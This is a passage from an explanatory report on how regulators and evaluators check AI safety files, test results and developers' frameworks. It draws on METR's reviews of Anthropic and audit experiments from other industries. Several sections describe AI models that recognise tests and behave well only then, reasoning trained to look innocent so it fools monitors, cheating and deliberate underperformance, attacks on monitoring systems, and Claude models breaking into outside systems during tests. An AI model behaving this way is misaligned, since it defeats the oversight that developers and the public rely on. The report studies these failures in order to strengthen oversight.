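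The overall grade weights all six areas equally. One of these, information sharing, gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. A reviewer interested in a model's safety will learn more from the separate grades than from the average. The choice of evidence can also reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts research and model cards, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

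A scorecard is most useful as a list of gaps that a reviewer can ask the developer to fill. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only 4 tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only 3 published evidence that their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's score came from having already seen the answers.

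### Reading one reported test

When a card does report a safety test, the reviewer has to decide how much weight to give the result. McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of excellent reporting, and reviewers can use it as a checklist for existing reports. A report that met all 28 criteria could still describe a dangerous model, because the standard covers how well a developer reports a test.

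A reviewer with less time can start with five questions. Suppose a 2026 system card contained this invented passage: "An early version of the model answered 62% of 200 virology questions correctly. The expert average is 68%, so the model does not give novices significant help."

| Question | What the passage gives | What to ask the developer for |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer test? | Answers to written questions | A test of how far novices get with the model's help, and a check for leaked questions |
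| On which version? | An early one | Results for the released version, or a list of later changes |
| How hard did testers try to draw out the ability? | Nothing | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, and how they scored refusals |
| Against what threshold, set when? | The expert average, with no date | A dated record showing that the company chose it before the test |
| What result would have stopped the release? | Nothing | The score, and who would have made the decision |

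Refusals alone could reverse the conclusion. A score of 62% on 200 questions means 124 correct answers. If the model refused 20 questions and the testers marked those as wrong, it answered 124 of the other 180 correctly, or 69%, which is above the expert average. A refusal doesn't show that the model was unable to answer, and a determined user may find a way round it. Even without any refusals, the margin of error on 200 questions is about 7 points either way, so the model's true score could be as high as the experts'.

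A company that sets the threshold after seeing the score can choose a comparison that the model passes, so the date of the threshold matters. If the company had compared the model with biology graduates instead of experts, 62% might have been a failing result. If no score would have stopped the release, the test may still be informative about the model, but it played no part in the decision the card seems to justify.

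Many frameworks are little help with these questions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 published policies, of which seven cover how testers should draw out a model's abilities and nine set conditions for halting a release. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies on how well they explain why their testing methods would match what a real attacker could do, and five scored zero.

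A test result that reveals a danger needs less checking than one that reveals none. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities in 2026 and wrote working attacks without human guidance, some for under $50 a run. More testing could only have made that result more worrying, so the reviewer can go straight to what the company did about it, such as restricting access or adding safeguards. When a company reports that its model failed a dangerous task, the conclusion that the model can't do it depends almost entirely on how hard the testers tried.

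Outside organisations may have seen details that a public card leaves out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, notes that several developers share many details with selected outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. Developers may have good reason not to publish details about weapons. A reviewer without access can still ask the developer which organisation saw the full results and whether it agreed with the conclusion.

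### Comparing frameworks with conduct

A reviewer can check whether a company followed its framework only where the company promised something that leaves a record. Microsoft committed to retesting its models at least every six months, so it should have dated results. The Korean company Naver promised tests every three months, or sooner if a model's performance rises sixfold. Under Google DeepMind's framework, safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary", so the company complies whether or not it updates them.

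Frameworks often cover the right subject but in vague terms. METR found accountability provisions in all 12 policies, yet Stelling and colleagues gave a median score of 20% for risk governance. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Many frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who would decide.

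Six of the companies that agreed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not done so when Stelling and colleagues finished their study. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still calling on Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish one.

xAI's case shows why a reviewer should read earlier versions. The company released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. They had only been a draft, and xAI may have had technical reasons for dropping them. But someone who read only the final version would not know that the company had once proposed a limit that its own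 model then passed.

Larger changes followed in 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute singles out version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, and urges Anthropic to restore the earlier commitment. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, so Anthropic's leading score of 34% applies to a policy it has since replaced.

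A company can reasonably make a pause conditional, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every company waits for the others, none may stop. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards slip across the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, provided well-funded rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. According to the institute, neither company has defined what would trigger a pause or who would judge whether the conditions were met.

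A company that loosens its framework before reaching a limit hasn't broken the framework, so California's penalties for breaching one's own framework may never apply, even though the public has lost the protection it expected. But revisions can be justified, since companies wrote their early thresholds with little experience of what the tests could measure. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment.

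A reviewer should obtain the version of the safety framework that was in force when the company made its decision, compare it with the previous version, and ask for the reason behind each weakened commitment. If the company raised a threshold a year before testing a model, it probably didn't do so to get that model approved. If it raised the threshold between the test and the release, the reviewer should also apply the old threshold and check whether the decision would have been different.

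### When candour looks worse than silence

A reviewer who looks hard for problems may penalize the companies that report them, as a reviewer who simply counted defeaters would have penalized DeepMind. Companies that make specific promises run a similar risk. Outsiders could compare Grok 4 with xAI's thresholds only because xAI had written them down, and they could not have faulted a company without thresholds for exceeding them.

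There is little direct evidence that companies are penalized for disclosing risks. Wan and colleagues argue that companies publish capability results because they help sell models, whereas publishing risks could increase liability and invite lawsuits. That could explain why 12 companies published capability tests at release but only 4 published risk tests. However, the other companies may never have run the risk tests, and Wan and colleagues didn't measure whether disclosure led to lawsuits or lost sales.

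But some evidence suggests that openness about a model's flaws doesn't always hurt its developer. On Hugging Face, the cards of the most downloaded models were more than twice as likely to discuss limitations as the average card, so admitting to them evidently didn't keep those models from becoming popular. The three most transparent companies in Wan and colleagues' index all sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know about the risks they take on. The scorecards also reward openness, since a company that discloses nothing gets no points. The Future of Life Institute praised Alibaba Cloud for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

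A developer is more likely to be penalized for disclosing a problem when someone compares two model cards without noticing what one of them omits. Suppose that developer A reports that its model tampered with 2% of test runs, while developer B doesn't mention tampering. B's rate is unknown, but a hurried reader may conclude that its model is safer. The reviewer can ask B to run the same test. Until B provides a figure, the reviewer should assume that its rate is at least as high as A's, because developers with bad results have more reason to leave them out.

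A's honesty is a reason to trust the rest of its card more, but it doesn't make the tampering less dangerous. If 2% is too high for the intended use, the reviewer should refuse A's model and not approve B's until there is a result for it.

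## Checking the AI system and the company behind the file

A reviewer who asks a developer for a missing test result still has to trust the developer's answer. The reviewer could instead examine the system or the company that runs it. The evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times since 2025 with different amounts of access, so its reviews give some idea of what more access adds.

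### One risk report, two reviews

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), one on misalignment and one on automated research, the danger that AI will take over or greatly speed up research, including AI research.

For the misalignment section, METR read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, not their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

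METR had much more information for the section on automated research. Besides the private version of the report, it had internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and it interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research since the previous report, so a careful reader would want to know whether the models had crossed the old one too.

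The two reviews addressed different questions, so comparing them only suggests that better access turned a general doubt into a specific warning. Faster research shows up in test scores and training records, but a model that hides its goals may leave no trace in any record. METR also put more work into the question of automated research. Its staff spent the equivalent of two and a half people's time over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about six person-months, compared with four for the outside review of DeepMind's safety case.

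Comparing the public and private versions of the same section is fairer. In the misalignment section, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In the public version's section on automated research, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A fact-checker with that figure could not have faulted the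 public sentence, because 1.97 is less than 2. The problem was that the public version left out Anthropic's doubt, which only someone with the private version could notice.

### What each level of access adds

Access comes in degrees. The table runs from the least to the most.

| Access | What it adds | What the reviewer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | The developer's argument and chosen evidence | What the developer took out |
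| Unredacted report | Withheld figures, examples and doubts | Whether the report describes the underlying data fairly |
| Written answers | Facts the developer had no reason to volunteer | Whether the answers are complete |
| Staff interviews | Explanations for the figures, and disagreements inside the company | Whether the staff are right |
| Raw data | Errors in the summaries, and results under other assumptions | What the company never recorded or did not hand over |
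| Testing the model | Behaviour that nobody at the company looked for | Whether the model behaves the same way outside a test |
| Employee-like access | How safeguards work in practice, and which questions to ask | Whatever the company keeps from most of its own staff |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice version of the company's risk report, concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the report using an unredacted copy, sample data from earlier alignment tests, written answers and staff interviews. Anthropic also gave METR a draft critique by its own stress-testing team. Such a critique is especially valuable because the team knows the company well enough to find weak points that an outsider would miss.

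Written answers from the developer help with questions that no outside test can settle. For instance, an evaluator can't tell from a model's test answers whether the developer trained it on similar tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it sent the company an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers made the evaluators more confident that the test results were not misleading. A company could lie in its answers, but a false written statement is riskier for it than leaving something out of a report.

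Interviews are most useful for learning why something happened. The data METR saw at Anthropic in autumn 2026 showed that the company's models were improving faster, but not why. According to Brinsa, one researcher said the team used to leave some ideas untested because coding each one could take up to two days, and that with AI's help they now tested many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, but called this estimate substantially uncertain.

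Staff estimates are less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because it estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the results.

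METR could use the scores themselves to repeat the analysis under different assumptions, as FDA statisticians do with patient data. The main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analyses of the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
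| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR still estimated roughly twice the earlier rate, partly because of evidence it could not publish, but said it would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. A reader who saw only the 1.9 figure would have been much too confident in it.

Reviewers who see the raw data can also catch mistakes in a summary. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing response as a negative one. A single error like this matters more in a small survey, and METR also criticised this one for its small sample.

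### When the system is better than its file

In its review of that February report, METR judged the file and the system separately and reached different verdicts, which evaluators rarely do. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR thought the survey was little evidence either way, and that the argument overlooked how AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence.

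METR agreed anyway, because it had run its own tests on the model after its release and there were no public reports of the model automating research in any important field. A reviewer with only the file might well have wrongly refused a model that METR considered very unlikely to cause this kind of catastrophe. Direct testing can therefore help developers of safe systems as well as expose unsafe ones. Anyone with enough skill can test a model that is already on sale, without working inside the company.

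Anthropic then revised the section. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revision, still concludes that the report does not adequately support its claim. METR published both reviews and recommends that readers rely on its review of the original text. If it had published only the later review, outsiders could not have seen how much of the file Anthropic had improved in response to criticism.

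Companies use their most capable models internally first, so testing only released models leaves those out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. METR had access to internal models and their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A model may consider a harmful plan and then give a harmless answer, and a tester who sees only the answer would miss the plan.

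Evaluators can also test the safeguards. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. METR has also examined OpenAI's internal monitoring and found weaknesses. Even an honest and complete safety file could not have listed these weaknesses, because the companies did not know about them.

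Giving outsiders access to a company's secrets creates a security risk, because each outsider who holds them is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

### Who decides what the public sees

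Anthropic had the right to veto the October review of its misalignment section and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In the November work, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published alongside its review of the section on automated research.

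The public could check less of the review for which METR had seen more material. This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic became more secretive in those two weeks, because reviewers with training data and interview notes have more confidential information to reveal than reviewers who have read only a report.

METR was free to say that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing items included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could also share its main conclusions, but wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Most outside readers are limited to a document-only review of METR's own assessment.

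Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa, but argued that the missing details had commercial value and that rivals could use them to accelerate their own research. This justification is stronger here than it would be elsewhere, because evidence about what is speeding up AI research could help others speed it up too, worsening the risk that METR was assessing. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how many of them were needed for safety.

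Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents, though she wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence. If they publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a good investigation from a poor one, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Published evidence also lets rival companies copy safety methods that work, and brings in scientists who don't stand to gain from faster development.

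Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Her argument is easier to apply to monitoring failures than to training methods, since a fixed vulnerability is rarely worth much to a competitor. In the pilot with four companies, METR reported that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. A second evaluator with the same access could check the evidence and say, without publishing it, whether it supported METR's conclusions and whether the redactions went further than necessary.

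### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had started. The company was also working with the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in talks with others.

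EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees have desks and company equipment at Anthropic. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it can't veto their conclusions about safety, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). These terms are better than those of the October review, under which Anthropic could have stopped publication.

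In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. One member of the team behind the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also says it took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models. Anthropic's standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate doesn't cover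 friendships or future jobs.

METR's published work is evidence that it doesn't simply do what Anthropic wants. It called one report far from adequate, found a counting error in another and publicly complained about redactions. But in its reviews of May, October and November 2026, it agreed each time that the risk it was assessing was low. An honest evaluator would do the same if the risk really was low, but so would an evaluator that criticises the details and is unwilling to reject the conclusion.

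The complaint about staffing is harder to judge. Two and a half people could not inspect everything at a large AI company, but six can do more, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Staff numbers also aren't the only factor. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

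Gyges's argument is strongest on authority. Partway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The company could also decline individual requests for information, although METR got more access than it had expected. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

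Amodei's comparison with banks fails here because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic describes the arrangement's purpose more modestly, as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. METR can serve that purpose without the power to stop a release, as long as it can tell the public when the company refuses to show it something. Forcing the company to disclose it would require a law. The European AI Office already has that power, and its staff would know better what to request if they had read an embedded evaluator's findings.

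### When a test of the model misleads

Reviewers with direct access to a model may still not know how it will behave. Many models can recognise when they are being tested, and a model with the goal of appearing safe would then behave well. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report and warns that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real work and in none of the tests it recognises. If it recognises none of 100 tests, its chance of passing them all is about 1 in 38,000. If it recognises 95, it can fail only the other five, and its chance of passing them all is 59%. A well-behaved model would always pass, so in the second case a perfect record is only 1.7 times as likely from a well-behaved model as from a misaligned one. Running another thousand tests of the same kind would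 help less than making a few of them harder to recognise.

When METR evaluated GPT-5, an AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. Such a review works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour, and a developer could destroy that link by training the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning. METR would need the developer's written answers to find out whether this had happened.

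A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests, and the models were online. The setup was only partly to blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which came out before the company disclosed the fourth case, blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

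Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic's most concrete tests of research ability have begun to saturate, meaning that models score too high for the tests to measure further improvement, according to an article on Webull. The company therefore lowered its confidence in its claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. A saturated test can still show that a model is capable, but not how far it is from a threshold above the top score.

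The evaluator also has to know which model it is testing. A developer may supply an early version, or one with its safeguards switched on, while its own staff use a later version without them. For the autumn assessment, METR got scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try them. It also learned when each model became available to most employees, which outsiders normally don't know. With these dates, an evaluator can ask why the version it received is not the newest in use. It can also repeat a few tests on the version the company sells. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the first set may not apply to the product.

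### Checks after approval

Even a perfect review describes a model, its safeguards and its users at only one moment. Some errors become apparent only afterwards, and Anthropic's four incidents show how easily a company can miss them.

Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, which it disclosed in July 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on that model in March, but the incident could not have been in the report because Anthropic did not find it until August.

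The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. That is reassuring, but the search could find only misbehaviour that involved the internet, and it relied on one of the company's own models to judge its models' conduct. METR has warned that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and says developers should therefore protect their logging tools as carefully as their security systems.

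The incident reports that California's state office must review can include only what a developer has found, so a reviewer should ask how the developer searched as well as how many incidents it found. A company that searches a small sample and reports no incidents has given much weaker evidence than one that searches hundreds of millions of records and reports four.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company downgraded its February verdict as a result.

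One remedy is for reviewers to write conditions into an approval, so that it lapses when the reasons for it no longer hold. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk from misalignment mainly because their abilities were limited. That is a good reason to accept those models, but it no longer holds once a more capable one replaces them. DeepMind similarly expected its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to cover only immediate successors within four months.

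| The approval relies on | It should lapse when |
|---|---|
| The model being unable to do something dangerous | A more capable version or new tools arrive, or a fixed date passes |
| A filter that blocks dangerous requests | The developer finds that the filter was off for any group of users |
| Monitoring that catches misbehaviour | Someone finds an incident that the monitoring missed |
| A test with room for higher scores | The model's score approaches the maximum |
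| A clean record | The developer discovers records that it had not searched |

The fixed date matters because the other conditions depend on someone noticing a change and reporting it. If the approval expires after six months unless the developer renews it, a developer that stops looking for problems loses it instead of keeping it by default. Renewal should require new results from the current version, because otherwise the developer could submit the old file with a new date.

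## Choosing, paying and testing the reviewers

When an approval expires, it has to go back to a reviewer, who may depend on the developer for access, money or future work. An experiment in India measured how such dependence affected pollution auditors' reports, and what happened when researchers removed most of it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution control board. To prevent collusion, the rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the board to decertify auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and people at the factories told researchers that a report could cost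 as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), far less than the measurements would cost.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories to use it for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
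- They paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

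Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. When the colleges took their own readings, they found 59% of factories over the limit. The auditors had put 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, but the colleges found only 19% there. Narrow compliance would not have looked strange to someone reading a single report.

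Across all pollutants, 29% of audits under the old system falsely showed a reading within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new system. The improvement therefore came mainly from changing the terms of the work, not from finding more honest auditors.

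Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Part of this is due to a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. The estimate drops to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the board reserves its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it cut off utilities at about one factory in ten. An AI regulator that received more honest evaluations but never acted on them could not expect a similar result.

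Duflo and colleagues introduced the system as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. But reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part had its own effect. The parts also support one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, for instance, a reputation for leniency would attract customers even if someone repeated some of the readings.

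### What a regulator with few evaluators could copy

Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms to share the work. Far fewer organisations can evaluate frontier AI models, and only a few developers build them.

Central payment is the easiest part to copy, because it works with any number of evaluators. Developers would pay into a fund, from which the regulator would pay evaluators a fixed fee that covers a proper investigation. New York already plans to charge large developers a share of its administrative costs, so it would have a way to collect the money. But central payment doesn't settle who controls publication. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but did not use it. The regulator's contract would have to give evaluators the right to publish their conclusions.

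Random assignment is possible even with three evaluators. The regulator would first exclude any with close ties to the developer, then draw lots among the rest. A developer could no longer drop an evaluator for being critical. If only one organisation understood biological weapons, say, the draw would make little difference, but the regulator could choose at random which of the developer's claims that organisation checks. Changing evaluators too often would waste what they have learned about a company, so an assignment might last two or three years.

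A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. If the first evaluator had falsified 3 of 30 results, rerunning 6 of the tests would give about an even chance of including at least one falsified result. This method can check test scores, but not a judgement that the overall risk is low.

Paying for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. The researchers could check the auditors against the colleges' readings, but most judgements about AI risk have no such standard. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with each other, they might choose easy tests or give the answer they expected their colleagues to give. A regulator could pay a bonus for test results that others can reproduce, and a flat fee for everything else.

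### Inspecting at random

A regulator can also choose at random what to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

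Their study is good evidence that inspections reduce injuries. It does not show that choosing workplaces at random is better than choosing the most dangerous ones, because the comparison group had no random inspections. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. This targeting may prevent more injuries per visit. Random visits have the advantage that firms can't predict them and researchers can measure their effect.

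Because there are so few AI developers, a regulator could inspect all of them, choosing the time and the part of the system at random. This could have helped when Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off for 11 months on its contractor platforms. Constantin reports that the setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so the logs would not have shown the problem. An inspector could have discovered it immediately by sending a forbidden request through a contractor platform.

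Suppose a company has 20 routes into its models and the filters are off on one of them. An inspector who tries three routes at random each month has a 56% chance of finding the gap within five months and an 83% chance within 11. The odds are modest, but the checks are cheap and would give the company a reason to look for gaps before the inspector did.

### An experiment with four versions of a safety case

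Independent reviewers may still favour a well-written file without noticing. To measure this, researchers could write one safety case in four versions, with strong or weak evidence and in plain or polished prose. At each level of evidence, the plain and polished versions would contain the same facts, figures and qualifications. Each reviewer would get one version at random and rate how well it supports the claim that the system is safe.

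Suppose that the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, were as follows.

| | Plain prose | Polished prose |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Weak evidence | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Strong evidence raises the average rating from 5.2 to 6.3, an effect of 1.1. Polished prose raises it from 5.55 to 5.95, an effect of 0.4. These reviewers therefore reward evidence more than prose, by 0.7. Subtracting the rating of the weak, polished case (5.4) from that of the strong, plain one (6.1) gives the same figure, because the other two versions cancel out. A negative result would mean that reviewers preferred a polished file with weak evidence to a plain one with strong evidence.

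Polish could still do harm even if the result were positive. If the regulator approved every case rated 5.2 or higher, polish alone would get the weak case approved.

The result also depends on how different the researchers make the versions. Evidence would seem to matter most if they compared excellent evidence with none, and prose might if they compared fluent writing with gibberish. To avoid this, they could collect real files and ask experts to rank them separately for evidence and writing. The four versions could then match the quality of files a quarter of the way from the top and bottom of each ranking. Another group should check that the editing has not changed the content, as it may have in the experiment on economics papers.

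The number of judgements needed in each of two compared groups is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the effect to be detected, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.2, which is what Feld and colleagues found for edited economics papers, n is 392. For an effect of 0.5, it is 63.

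| Comparison | Total judgements to detect 0.2 | Total judgements to detect 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All polished versions with all plain ones | 784 | 126 |
| The strong, plain version with the weak, polished one | 1,568 | 252 |

The second comparison needs twice as many judgements because it uses only two of the four versions. Researchers who only want to know whether prose matters can therefore run a much smaller experiment than those who want to know whether it matters more than evidence.

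Few regulators could find 784 qualified reviewers, but 98 could provide the same number of judgements if each rated eight short cases about different systems, two in each version. Since every reviewer would rate both plain and polished cases, differences in strictness would largely cancel out. The analysis would have to allow for repeated judgements by the same person, and the eight systems might not be typical. Short cases could also exaggerate the influence of prose, as the quick readings of economics papers may have done.

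A brief search found no published experiment of this kind on safety cases, though one may exist. Hobbs's experiment on notation concerned how analysts build an argument, not how reviewers judge one.

### Which flaws to plant

Researchers could use the same files to test whether reviewers find planted errors, as the *BMJ* did with journal articles. In the safety case for the bank's coding model, they could insert the faulty inference that a set of changes is safe because engineers approved each change separately. They could also leave out a hazard, such as the model's ability to edit the automatic checks that engineers rely on.

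A careful reader can find the faulty inference in the file, but to notice the missing hazard, the reviewer has to know how the bank's software works and think of something that isn't in the file. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that most research on the logical soundness of safety cases deals with fallacies. A test of only fallacies would favour reviewers who are good at logic but might still miss the kind of hazard that the Nimrod safety case left out.

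Researchers should also include files without planted flaws and count each reviewer's mistaken objections, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every planted flaw. They should give credit for real problems they did not plant, because experts may find hazards the researchers overlooked.

Comparing the plain and polished versions would then show whether polish hides flaws, which neither the *BMJ* trial nor the experiment on economics papers could test. If reviewers found 60% of the missing hazards in plain files but only 40% in polished ones, the regulator would have a specific reason to change how it reads files.

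### Language models as reviewers

A regulator with few staff may want to have a language model read the files. Developers already use models to judge other models' answers, so researchers have closely studied what influences these judgements.

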